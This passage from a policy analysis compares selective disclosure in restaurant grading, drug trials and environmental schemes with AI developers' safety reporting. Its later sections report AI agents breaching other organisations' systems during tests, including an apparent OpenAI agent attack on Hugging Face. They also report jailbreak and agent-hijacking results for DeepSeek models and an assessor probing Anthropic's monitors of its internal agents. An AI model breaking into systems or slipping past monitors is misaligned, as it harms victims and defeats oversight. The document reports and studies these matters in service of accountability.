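Los Angeles County made restaurants post their hygiene grades in the late 1990s. Jin and Leslie, two of the researchers in the Maricopa study, found in 2003 that restaurants' sales then depended more on hygiene and that fewer people went to hospital with food-borne illnesses. Customers evidently had not fully worked out how clean each restaurant was before the grades were posted. But an article in the magazine Choices reports that chain restaurants already had better hygiene on average than others, because they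 had reputations to protect.

Jin and colleagues list other markets in which voluntary disclosure stayed incomplete. They cite Jin's 2005 study of how competition affects American health plans' incentive to disclose, and note that many universities publicised only the rankings in which they did well.

### Antidepressant trials

Before a company runs trials of a new drug it wants to sell in the United States, it must register them with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and state how it will measure success. It must later give the FDA the results and the raw data. But doctors mostly learn about trials from medical journals. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's records with the journals for 12 antidepressants that the FDA approved between 1987 and 2004. To confirm that a trial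 was unpublished, they searched databases and wrote to the companies.

| | Trials | Positive according to the FDA | Positive according to the journals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 51 | 37 (73%) | 48 (94%) |
| Unpublished | 23 | 1 (4%) | – |
| All | 74 | 38 (51%) | – |

Journal readers would have concluded that 94% of the trials were positive, but the FDA considered only 51% positive. Unpublished trials account for about half of this 43-point error. 31% of the trials were unpublished, and the share the FDA considered positive was 68 points lower among them than among published trials, so the bias formula gives 21 points. The other 22 points come from 11 trials that the FDA did not consider positive but that the articles presented as positive. In nine of these, the article left out the result on the measure the company had chosen in advance, and in the other two it gave more prominence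 to a better result.

A missing article was strong evidence of a disappointing drug trial. Companies or journals did not publish 61% of the trials that were not positive, compared with 3% of the positive ones. A missing article therefore multiplied the odds of a disappointing result by about 23, compared with 1.6 for a missing restaurant grade. The difference is mostly because restaurants often hid good results and drug companies almost never did.

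The drugs still worked better than placebo, but by less than the journals suggested. Turner and colleagues measured the benefit as an effect size, the difference between the drug and placebo groups in standard deviations. In the FDA's data, the average was 0.37 for published trials and 0.15 for unpublished ones. The average for all 74 trials was 0.31, but in the journal articles it was 0.41, or 32% higher. The researchers could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. An AI developer can post a system card on its own website, so an editor's rejection cannot explain a missing one.

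The share of trials left unpublished varied greatly between antidepressants, even though they all had the same regulator. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that fluoxetine (Prozac) had no unpublished trials, while 67% of bupropion trials were unpublished. Even for fluoxetine, the effect was about a tenth smaller in the FDA's data than in the journals, because of how the articles presented the results.

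In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022), Turner, Cipriani and colleagues repeated the analysis with 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones (47%). The researchers put the earlier rate for negative trials at 11%, although the counts in the original study give three in 36, or 8%. The average overstatement of a drug's benefit fell from 0.10 to 0.05.

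New rules on registering trials and reporting their results came into force between the two sets of trials and may have helped. But the newer trials were also about three times as large, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules. Not all the companies had improved. Most of the unpublished trials were of one drug, vilazodone, which had two positive trials, both published, and five negative trials, none published.

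### Responsible Care and the greenhouse-gas registry

Turner and colleagues could assume that a published trial was more likely than an unpublished one to have gone well. Assuming that participants were more likely than non-participants to have performed well would have misled readers of reports from two American environmental schemes.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in October 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's codes, which covered over 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste and pollution, but each company decided by how much. Each company also assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The programme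 required no outside check, and the association had not expelled any member for failing to meet the codes.

King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* studied about 1,500 chemical firms, of which 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The members were mostly large and owned about a third of the factories. To compare them with other firms, the researchers used a federal database to which factories must report their emissions of toxic chemicals. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated how much a factory of a given size in a given line of business would normally emit.

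Relative to this benchmark, members emitted more than non-members. They also tended to be better known and more focused on chemicals, but the link between pollution and membership remained after King and Lenox allowed for these differences. The researchers found no sign that members improved faster than other firms, which counts against the innocent explanation that the dirtiest firms joined because they had the most to learn.

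In one analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members. In another, of changes within each firm, the difference was not statistically significant. That second analysis could detect an effect only in firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, so it provides little evidence about the founding members. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that membership slowed improvement, but more confident that it did not speed it up. They also acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. Similarly, an AI developer that tests its models more thoroughly could look less safe because it is likely to find more to report.

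The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years of data. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox credits this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. Responding to the findings in the same article, Yosie, a defender of Responsible Care, said that the programme had since replaced its codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification.

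Under a 1992 law, companies could report reductions in their greenhouse-gas emissions to a voluntary US Department of Energy registry. Lyon and Kim compared eight years of reports from electricity companies with fuel-use data that the companies had to file with another federal agency (University of Michigan, *Power companies turn on the greenwash*, 2007). In 323 of 550 reports (59%), the company's emissions had risen. Companies that did not take part tended to reduce their emissions.

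Lyon said the companies were taking advantage of lax rules, not lying. A company could report on a single project instead of its whole business. It could also measure its reduction against any year from 1987 to 1990, the average of those years or a hypothetical figure. A company whose emissions rose from 100 to 110 could still report a reduction of five at one power station, or a reduction of ten from the 120 it said it would otherwise have emitted.

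The participants were generally large companies facing growing demand for electricity, which would push up their emissions whatever effort they made, so the comparison does not prove that they tried less hard than the companies that stayed out. It does show that readers could not treat participation as a sign of falling emissions. *Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011), the published version of the study, also models how companies decide how much to cut and what to disclose. The Department of Energy changed the rules in 2006 to require companywide figures.

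### Why poor performers join a scheme that does not check them

If nobody checks the members of a scheme, outsiders cannot tell good members from bad ones, so they give every member the same credit. The firms with the most to gain from joining may then be those in the most trouble. Suppose joining costs a firm $2 million and the credit is worth $1 million to any member. A clean firm that nobody is criticising stays out, because it would lose $1 million. A polluter that expects membership to also save it $3 million in lawsuits and bad publicity joins, because it would gain $2 million.

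King and Lenox describe several such savings. Environmental groups and regulators are more likely to target a poor performer, so it gains more from a scheme that makes companies look alike. After an accident or in a lawsuit, it can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice. It may also learn from better-run members. The protection lasts only while outsiders find it hard to measure each member's performance.

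Nash observes in a chapter for the National Academies that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government see as untrustworthy, lacking in self-control or inherently unsafe. The existence of a code is therefore better evidence of public distrust of an industry than of the quality of its firms.

Good performers sometimes join unchecked schemes too. A scandal anywhere in the chemical industry hurts a large company such as DuPont so much that it may join in the hope of improving the others. Responsible Care therefore attracted both companies with a reputation to protect and companies that needed cover, and no one could tell from membership alone which kind a company was.

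Outside checks can stop badly run companies from using membership of a voluntary scheme as cover. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up to regulate themselves. The institute twice gave the government regulator its assessment of a member, and the regulator then carried out its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective schemes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

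Firms that take part are therefore likely to be better than those that stay out if taking part reveals their results on a scale they did not choose and someone else confirms those results. They may well be worse if firms can take part without a good result and critics focus on poor performers. If customers already have good information from elsewhere, as with the restaurant reviews, the best firms may stay out along with the worst.

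Poor performers do not always hide bad news when they can. Kim and Cheng (2024), in *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality*, note that recent research contradicts the usual view that such firms publicise the good and conceal the bad. Their study of American listed companies supports an explanation based on financial materiality, or how much a piece of information matters to investors. A developer may therefore report a technical failure that no customer or investor cares about, so it helps to consider which results would harm the developer if revealed.

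### Comparing the schemes with AI safety reporting

The table compares the five schemes for which researchers could see what silent firms had not reported. The gaps for restaurants and drug trials are calculated from the studies' counts and percentages.

| Scheme | Could readers check a report? | Cost of taking part | Penalty for bad results or silence | Share silent | Gap between participants and the rest |
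|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad-dressing labels | Yes, the labels were credible | Low | The fattest dressings lost sales once labelled | Most higher-fat dressings | All low-fat dressings had labels |
| Maricopa restaurant grades | Yes, an inspector gave the grade | No fee, but a manager had to decide | A "not participating" notice online | 42% of inspections | As made up 70% of posted grades and 49% of missing ones |
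| Older antidepressant trials | Only by finding the FDA's reviews | Writing an article and getting a journal to accept it | Little for leaving a trial unpublished | 31% of trials | 73% of published trials were positive, and 4% of the others |
| Responsible Care | No | Adopting the codes | No expulsions for failing to meet the codes | About nine in ten firms | Members polluted more than comparable firms |
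| Greenhouse-gas registry | Only by using separate fuel data | Low for firms with cheap cuts to report | None for reporting only favourable projects | Not known | Emissions rose in 59% of participants' reports and tended to fall at other firms |

System cards have most in common with the antidepressant trials. The developer designs and runs the tests, can see the results before deciding whether to publish, and writes them up. It can therefore leave out a bad result or describe it flatteringly, and for antidepressants these two practices misled readers by about the same amount. But the FDA had a list of every trial, with the measure of success fixed in advance, while no outsider has a complete list of AI developers' safety tests.

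The drug companies published some trials and left out others, which is like an AI developer leaving out one test or one model. Turner and colleagues' figures are therefore weaker evidence about a developer that has never published a safety report.

The restaurant grades suggest that some silent developers may have good results. Anthropic, for example, scored fairly well in the 2025 transparency index without submitting a report, though there is no evidence that it stayed out as a countersignal. But an AI developer's silence is more suspicious than a restaurant's. The restaurants had to decide whether to take part before they were inspected, and they gained little by declining because anyone could look up their violations.

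Fat content is easier to compare than safety, because it is a single number that any laboratory can measure. But one lesson from the dressings probably applies here too: even if every developer that publishes no reports falls short of the best, some may fall only slightly short and others far short.

Signing a pledge such as the Seoul commitments is closer to joining Responsible Care, because signatories write their own safety frameworks and choose their own thresholds, much as chemical companies chose their own targets. A company that submits a report under the OECD's Hiroshima framework must at least describe what it does, but the OECD does not verify the description. In both cases, taking part is weak evidence of good safety practice, and a company may have joined because it was under pressure.

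Just as the electricity companies could choose a baseline, an AI developer can often choose which tests to report, which earlier model to compare the new one with, and how hard to try to draw out a dangerous ability. It could truthfully report that its new model refuses harmful requests more often than the old one, even if the new model is more dangerous overall because it is far more capable.

The limited evidence from the AI industry suggests that companies that stay out do worse on average. They scored lower than participants on both the Future of Life Institute's index and the transparency index. But taking part itself raised scores, so neither gap can be used to estimate the difference in compliance.

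Using a gap from another industry would be even less reliable. In the hypothetical industry of 20 developers, half are silent, and the published reports show that 90% of the others comply. The restaurants' gap of 21 points would give an estimate of about 80% for the whole industry, and the antidepressant trials' gap of 68 points would give 56%. If the industry were like Responsible Care, the silent developers might comply more often than the others, and the true rate would then be above 90%.

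The size of a gap also depends on the standard the reader applies. The same restaurant inspections give a gap of 21 points for earning an A and roughly 10 points for earning at least a B. Likewise, an AI safety standard that nearly every developer can meet would produce a different gap from a demanding one, even if the same developers stayed silent. A gap can also vary between products and shrink over time, as the antidepressant trials showed.

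Researchers can measure these gaps only in industries where someone else holds the missing information. King and Lenox note that they studied one of the most closely measured industries, in a country with elaborate public reporting rules, and that a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. Firms may also behave differently when outside records exist. A restaurant that knows its violations are online has less reason to refuse a grade than a developer has to withhold results nobody else can see, so the measured gaps could be a poor guide to industries without such records.

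## Checking silent developers with evidence they do not control

No outsider holds AI developers' unpublished safety results the way the FDA holds the results of drug trials. But outsiders can test any model the public can use, even if its developer has published no report. They can also learn about a developer from incidents, lawsuits, employees and customers.

### What a fair comparison would need

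To compare silent developers with the rest directly, a researcher would list the developers in advance, sort them by whether they had published the report in question, and run the same test on every developer's main model under the same conditions. The difference between the two groups' averages is *P* − *Q* in the bias formula, a value readers normally have to guess.

The access a researcher needs depends on the test. Testing safeguards requires the model as customers get it, with all its filters running. Testing dangerous abilities requires a version that does not refuse, because a refusal hides what the model can do. Developers of closed models usually give this version only to testers they have chosen. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI and Meta gave some outside testers such a version before release. Z.ai said it had commissioned no outside testing before release, and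 the institute found no public mention of any for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. If a developer releases its model's weights, however, outsiders can run the model themselves and get around its safeguards, so a silent developer with open weights is easier to test than one with a closed model.

Silent developers may also differ from those that publish reports in country, in the size and age of their models, and in whether they release weights. Size could matter a good deal. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 264 prompts, first unchanged and then rewritten as jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11% to 19% overall, but by about 21 percentage points for the three smallest models, which implies that the five larger models hardly changed on average. The researchers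 call the size difference tentative because they tested so few models.

Whether to adjust for these differences depends on the question. Correcting an industry average requires the unadjusted gap between silent and publishing developers, while judging a silent Chinese developer with open weights requires comparing it with similar developers that publish. Testing one group with safeguards on and the other with them off would spoil both comparisons.

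A researcher could also compare models from the same developer. For example, OpenAI published a system card for o3 but not for GPT-4.1, and o3 did better in Anthropic's tests. But o3 is a different type of model, so the difference in results may have had nothing to do with the missing card.

### US government tests of Chinese models

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) came close to the comparison in September 2025. It ran 19 benchmarks on three models from DeepSeek, which has published no safety framework, and four from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. Agents based on that DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times more likely than agents based on the US models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them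 from the user's task.

These differences are large, but they involve only one silent developer, a Chinese company that releases its weights. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran the weights locally instead of using the vendor's service. The result therefore excludes any filters the service adds. One of the four US models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, also has open weights. A separate score for it would help show how much open weights contribute to the gap, but CAISI's summary gives one combined figure for the US models.

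CAISI also chose DeepSeek because it is Chinese. A government plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as evidence that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". This does not make the measurements wrong, but it does mean that DeepSeek was not picked at random from the silent developers.

CAISI's later evaluations are less useful for comparing safeguards. CAISI (2026) measured only the capabilities and cost of DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with US models released about two months earlier, while CAISI's tests put it level with one released about eight months earlier. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's results to rule out errors in its setup. DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks seems to have made the model look more capable than it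 is, but this doesn't show that the model is less safe than DeepSeek claims.

CAISI (2026) finished assessing Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 8 July, three weeks after the model's release. GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the US models, but CAISI found it potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. Those models are also Chinese and open-weight, so neither trait can explain the difference. Neither Z.ai nor DeepSeek has published a framework, but Z.ai is more forthcoming because it answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. The result fits the idea that developers who disclose more have better safeguards, but it is a single case.

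In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The agencies had switched off the US closed models' safeguards for the comparison (TechInformed, *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*), so their tests can compare the models' hacking abilities but not how well each developer's safeguards work.

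CAISI has also concentrated on leading Chinese models. It described an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, as the most capable from a Chinese company when it was released, and said much the same of V4 Pro. Less capable models from silent developers may never get a government evaluation. Some government findings about American models stay private. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators prefer not to publish their full findings, citing government testing by CAISI and the UK institute as an example.

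### The same benchmarks for eight developers

In May 2026, the Future of Life Institute gathered scores on four public sets of safety benchmarks for eight of the nine companies it assesses. HELM Safety covers risks such as violence, fraud and discrimination. AIR-Bench measures how often a model appropriately refuses requests in 314 risk categories. TrustLLM covers areas including truthfulness, privacy and fairness. The Center for AI Safety's dashboard combines six tests, including resistance to manipulation and refusal of dangerous virology questions. The group averages below come from these scores.

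| Developer | Published a framework | Releases weights of leading models | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Dashboard (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | No | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | No | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 |
| xAI | Yes | No | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 |
| Alibaba | No | No | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 |
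| Z.ai | No | Yes | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 |
| Mistral | No | Yes | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 |
| *Average with a framework* | | | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 45.5 |
| *Average without* | | | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 60.1 |

The developers without a framework did worse on average on all four measures. Under the bias formula, a reader who saw only the four developers with a framework would overestimate the average HELM Safety score of all eight by 0.05, half the gap between the two groups.

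Most of these gaps depend heavily on one developer's results. Without Mistral, the silent group would be ahead on AIR-Bench (0.86 to 0.83) and level on TrustLLM. Mistral's model may also be older than the others, since its version number suggests it dates from December 2025. Google's HELM Safety score appears to leave out a zero on one of the five tests. Counting that zero would narrow the gap from 0.10 to 0.06, though the zero may come from a failed test run.

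Chance could also explain some of the gaps. There are 70 ways to pick four of the eight developers. In 28 of them, the chosen four lead on AIR-Bench by at least as much as the developers with a framework do. The same is true of only seven on HELM Safety and three on the dashboard, so the dashboard gap is the hardest to explain by chance.

Two of the dashboard's tests, on which higher scores are worse, account for most of the gap between developers with and without a framework. On dangerous virology questions, all four developers without a framework scored between 98 and 100, which implies that their models refused almost none. xAI and Anthropic scored 44 and 42, but OpenAI scored 84 and Google did as badly as the four without a framework. On resistance to malicious instructions, developers with a framework averaged 61, and the three without one that had a result averaged 86. These weaknesses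 match what CAISI found in DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models. The groups differed little on whether a model lies under pressure (32 and 36).

Whether a model has open weights explains its HELM Safety score better than whether its developer publishes a framework. All five closed models scored at least 0.87, and the highest score went to a model from Alibaba, which has no framework. All three open-weight models scored 0.81 or less. Separating the two explanations would require open-weight models from developers that publish frameworks, and this group has none.

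The results also depend on the type of report. If we instead sort the eight by whether they answered the institute's survey, Z.ai and xAI swap groups, and the gap on AIR-Bench roughly doubles. Outside tests are also missing some results. Meta has published a framework and answered the survey, but the institute had no benchmark scores for Meta's new model, Muse Spark.

Outsiders can score the safety frameworks that developers publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rates 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Developers without a framework have no score, so the study cannot show how their practices compare. The study assesses written commitments, so a framework can score well even if its developer does not follow it.

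### Who disclosed the incidents of 2026

In 2026, several developers' AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems during testing. In one case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. The public first heard of the attack from Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). OpenAI and two outside organisations published detailed reports on 26 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026).

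On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). In September, it disclosed a fourth incident (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, September 2026). Google confirmed a case of its own after a press report.

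The timing suggests that one disclosure may have prompted another. Anthropic's first announcement came two weeks after Hugging Face's and at least three months after the earliest test. News of the attack may have led Anthropic to search its own records, or made it more confident that it would not be singled out for admitting a breach. It may also have expected someone else to reveal the breaches. But Anthropic could have been preparing the announcement anyway. We would need to know when it first learned of each breach to tell these explanations apart.

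OpenAI and Anthropic have the two highest overall scores in the Future of Life Institute's index, but a count of disclosed incidents would make them look like the most dangerous developers. A developer can disclose only the breaches it notices, and better monitoring will find more. A developer that has disclosed no incidents may have had none, or it may have missed them or kept them quiet. Victims can reveal some undisclosed incidents, but only if they detect the intrusion and can trace it to a developer.

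### Lawsuits, leaks and customers

Lawsuits can reveal facts that a developer would not publish, but they need an identifiable victim and a court that will hear the case. The Future of Life Institute describes a suit in which a Texas couple allege that ChatGPT told their son it was safe to combine two drugs, and that the combination killed him. They also allege that OpenAI had removed safeguards that would have ended such conversations. These are one side's claims. ChatGPT also has a huge number of users, and a developer that sells mainly to businesses is less likely to face such a suit. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon but has not yet done so, there is no victim to bring a suit.

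Regulators may publish findings about developers that publish little themselves, but only on matters they have the power to investigate. For example, a Chinese cybersecurity agency found that a Z.ai chatbot had collected information without users' authorisation. The finding is useful evidence about privacy at a company without a safety framework, but it has little bearing on dangerous capabilities.

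Leaks depend on employees who know about a problem and are willing to talk. Twelve OpenAI employees reportedly flagged a user's conversations as a sign of imminent danger and recommended telling the Canadian police. OpenAI banned the account, and eight months later the user killed eight people. The public knows about this internal disagreement because the press reported it.

The institute's reviewers found problems in how OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had treated employees who raised concerns, including complaints of retaliation. The index has no such reports for DeepSeek, Mistral or Z.ai. A company with fewer employees or less press attention will tend to produce fewer leaks, however it behaves. A company will also tend to produce fewer leaks if its employees are too frightened to speak. Meta, for instance, has enforced an agreement that forbids criticism of the company.

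Customers have more access than most outsiders and a practical reason to test. Microsoft, for example, got unfavourable results for Grok 4, whose developer had been slow to publish its own report. But a cloud company is most likely to test models that it plans to offer. It has little reason to publish results for a model it rejects early, and it may not want to embarrass a supplier.

Some evidence that looks independent is still under the developer's control. Anthropic and OpenAI pay outsiders to find ways around their models' safeguards, but make them sign confidentiality agreements. OpenAI and Google also have the final say over what their system cards include about outside testers' findings. A reader should therefore check who could have blocked a result from being published, as well as who ran the test.

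### Assessors inside the company

An embedded assessor works inside a developer, with access similar to an employee's to its systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two assessments of this kind. In March 2026, a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The assessor found several vulnerabilities Anthropic had not known about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident.

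Assessors can find problems this way that no test of a public model would reveal, but they still depend on the developer for access. At OpenAI, they could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to examine that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Both hosts chose to let assessors in, and both already publish more than most developers. The two assessments therefore provide no direct evidence about silent developers. Charnock and colleagues note that developers may worry that assessors will uncover improprieties that create legal or reputational risks. A developer that expects bad findings has the most reason to refuse an assessment and to withhold a system card.

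Comparing hosts with other developers could also be unfair to the hosts, because nobody has looked for the same weaknesses in the other developers. Readers should instead look at how a host's results change from one assessment to the next and whether it fixes what the assessors find.

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded assessors, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised a continuing arrangement. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. A developer could still weaken an assessment by choosing its timing, narrowing its scope or keeping the findings private. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access and detailed public reports at least every quarter. They would let developers redact sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

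If most leading developers accept assessors on these terms, a refusal will become stronger evidence of a problem. Only two companies have hosted an assessment so far, so not having hosted one is very weak evidence about a developer.

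## Spotting what published reports leave out

A developer that publishes a report can still hide bad test results by leaving them out. Suppose a reader would expect ten tests in a system card, and the model passed six and failed four. If the developer reports all six passes but only one failure, the card shows a pass rate of 86% instead of 60%. The same bias formula applies, with tests in place of developers. The developer left out 30% of the tests, and the pass rate is 86 points higher among the reported tests than among the omitted ones, so the bias is 0.30 × 86, or about 26 points.

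### Why a missing test is harder to see

Outsiders can use a list of developers to identify those that publish nothing, but they have no list of the tests each developer ran to check for missing results. *Evaluation Cards* notes that developers report an inconsistent set of tests, which makes the gaps "extremely difficult to define". Its database covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. If that party had left the result out, readers would have had no other score to alert them to the omission.

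Omissions may become more common when the law requires a report. Today, a developer with a bad cyberattack result can withhold it by not publishing a card at all. If a law requires a card but doesn't specify which tests to include, the developer can publish one without that test. Every developer then publishes a card, but readers still don't learn the result. In *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) warn that companies may respond to mandatory disclosure about child sexual abuse material (CSAM) with vague statements unless there are clear standards for auditing them.

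Nearly every popular open-weight model on Hugging Face has a model card, but many of the cards contain little about safety. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* examined the site's 500 most-downloaded open-weight models in January 2026 and found that 498 had a card, but only 376 had safety-specific content. The second figure overstates how many cards report safety tests, because the researchers searched for keywords, and a card can mention a danger without reporting a test for it. Many safety sections contained only general warnings, such as that the model may generate harmful content. The amount of safety documentation depended on who made the model and was almost unrelated to how often people downloaded it.

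### More about capabilities than risks

In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, 12 of the 13 developers tested their main model's capabilities before release and published the results when they released it. Only four did the same for risks. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because capability scores help sell a model, while risk results could expose the developer to lawsuits. The index counted only results published at release, so risk results published a month later don't count.

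Nine of the 13 disclosed which risks they had considered, so at least five listed risks without publishing results for them at release. Similarly, eight developers described the safeguards they had trained into their model, but only three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published tests of how well these worked. A developer's own list of risks or safeguards is therefore a good place to start looking for missing results.

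In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 reports that developers published at release and 183 later sources, mostly from outsiders, on how well they covered seven topics, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact declined over time. Outsiders covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but they could not fill every gap, since only the developer knows where its data came from or what training cost.

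In interviews, developers told Reuel and colleagues that they gave these disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators cared about them. Many of the omissions may therefore reflect a lack of interest rather than a bad result. Readers still lack the information they need, but an omission for this reason is weaker evidence of what the developer would have found.

Kale and colleagues checked the documentation of 14 popular image and video generators for tests related to child safety. Five had no public card, among them Midjourney and xAI's Grok Imagine. Of the nine with public cards, only OpenAI's Sora and Sora 2 had cards that covered child safety and CSAM. A reader who counted only missing cards would find five of the 12 gaps on this topic. Kale and colleagues caution that a developer may have safeguards it has not documented.

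### Results with and without safeguards

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should report tests of dangerous abilities both without safeguards (pre-mitigation) and with them (post-mitigation), because either result can mislead without the other. Suppose a card reports only that a model refuses 99% of requests for help with biological weapons. If the model knows little biology, a successful jailbreak would achieve little. If it has expert knowledge, the remaining 1% matters a great deal, and releasing the weights would be dangerous because users could remove the safeguards. If a card reports only a dangerous ability, readers can't judge whether the safeguards are good enough to offer the model through a controlled service.

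A developer that reports only one of the two results can pick the more flattering one. Bowen and colleagues reviewed what leading developers had published about models released mostly in 2024.

| Developer and model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Detailed results | Detailed results |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Whether the model crossed set thresholds | None |
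| Google, Gemini 1.5 | None | Results, but no refusal rates |
| Alibaba, Qwen-2 | None | A brief test of harmful requests |
| DeepSeek, V3 | None | None |

Meta doesn't fit into the table because it wrote one sentence about whether Llama 3.1 could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and did not say which version it had tested. In Meta's separate cybersecurity tests, a version it described as having no guardrails still refused some requests. Anthropic called its test version "low-refusal" without saying how often it refused. Readers therefore need the refusal rate as well as the label.

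### A checklist for omissions

The reader should write the list of expected tests before opening the report, because a well-organised card makes its own selection of tests seem natural. The list can draw on three sources:

- **The developer's safety framework.** Add every dangerous ability it promises to test for, and note the threshold for each.
- **Its last comparable report.** Add every test in it. A developer may drop a test because newer models all get full marks, but it can say so.
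- **Rivals' reports.** These reveal risks that the developer's own framework ignores. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's much longer ones. Length is a crude measure, however, and comparing the cards test by test is more informative.

The reader then gives each expected test one of four marks.

| Mark | When to use it |
|---|---|
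| Reported | The developer gives the result, the version tested, whether safeguards were on, and the threshold |
| Partly reported | One of these is missing, or the developer gives a conclusion without the result behind it |
| Explained | There is no result, but the developer gives a reason that outsiders can at least partly check |
| Absent | A search of the report, its appendices and the developer's website finds neither a result nor a reason |

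The next step is to check which model the developer tested for each reported result. Abraham and Bucknall found that seven of nine providers published numerical safety results, but only five documented a way for customers to request one fixed version of a model. A product name is not enough to identify the version, because developers can replace the model behind it, as DeepSeek has done several times with "deepseek-chat" since introducing the name in May 2024. A developer can also release one model in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model, but the Fable form has extra safeguards for fields such as biology and cybersecurity, so anyone reading a biology score needs to know which form Anthropic tested.

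The last step is to look for thresholds, tests or promises that changed after the developer knew the result. The reader should judge a result against the framework in force when the developer ran the test, using an archived copy if necessary. Many cards also have a changelog. According to the one in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the company edited its description of an earlier commitment within days of release. The original description covered "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5, and the new wording covered "all future frontier models". The new wording is narrower, but Anthropic said it matched the original promise in the Opus 4.5 card, which readers can check.

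A changelog can also reveal errors that made a result hard to interpret. Anthropic originally said in its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 that it had trained the model only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. It later corrected the report to say that the training data also included public test questions, though the reported scores came from a separate set. OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests nearly three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra and put the new results in an appendix. These changes don't suggest concealment, since both companies recorded them. If a developer edits a report without a changelog, only someone who saved the earlier copy can detect the change.

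### Claude Opus 5 against Claude Opus 4.8

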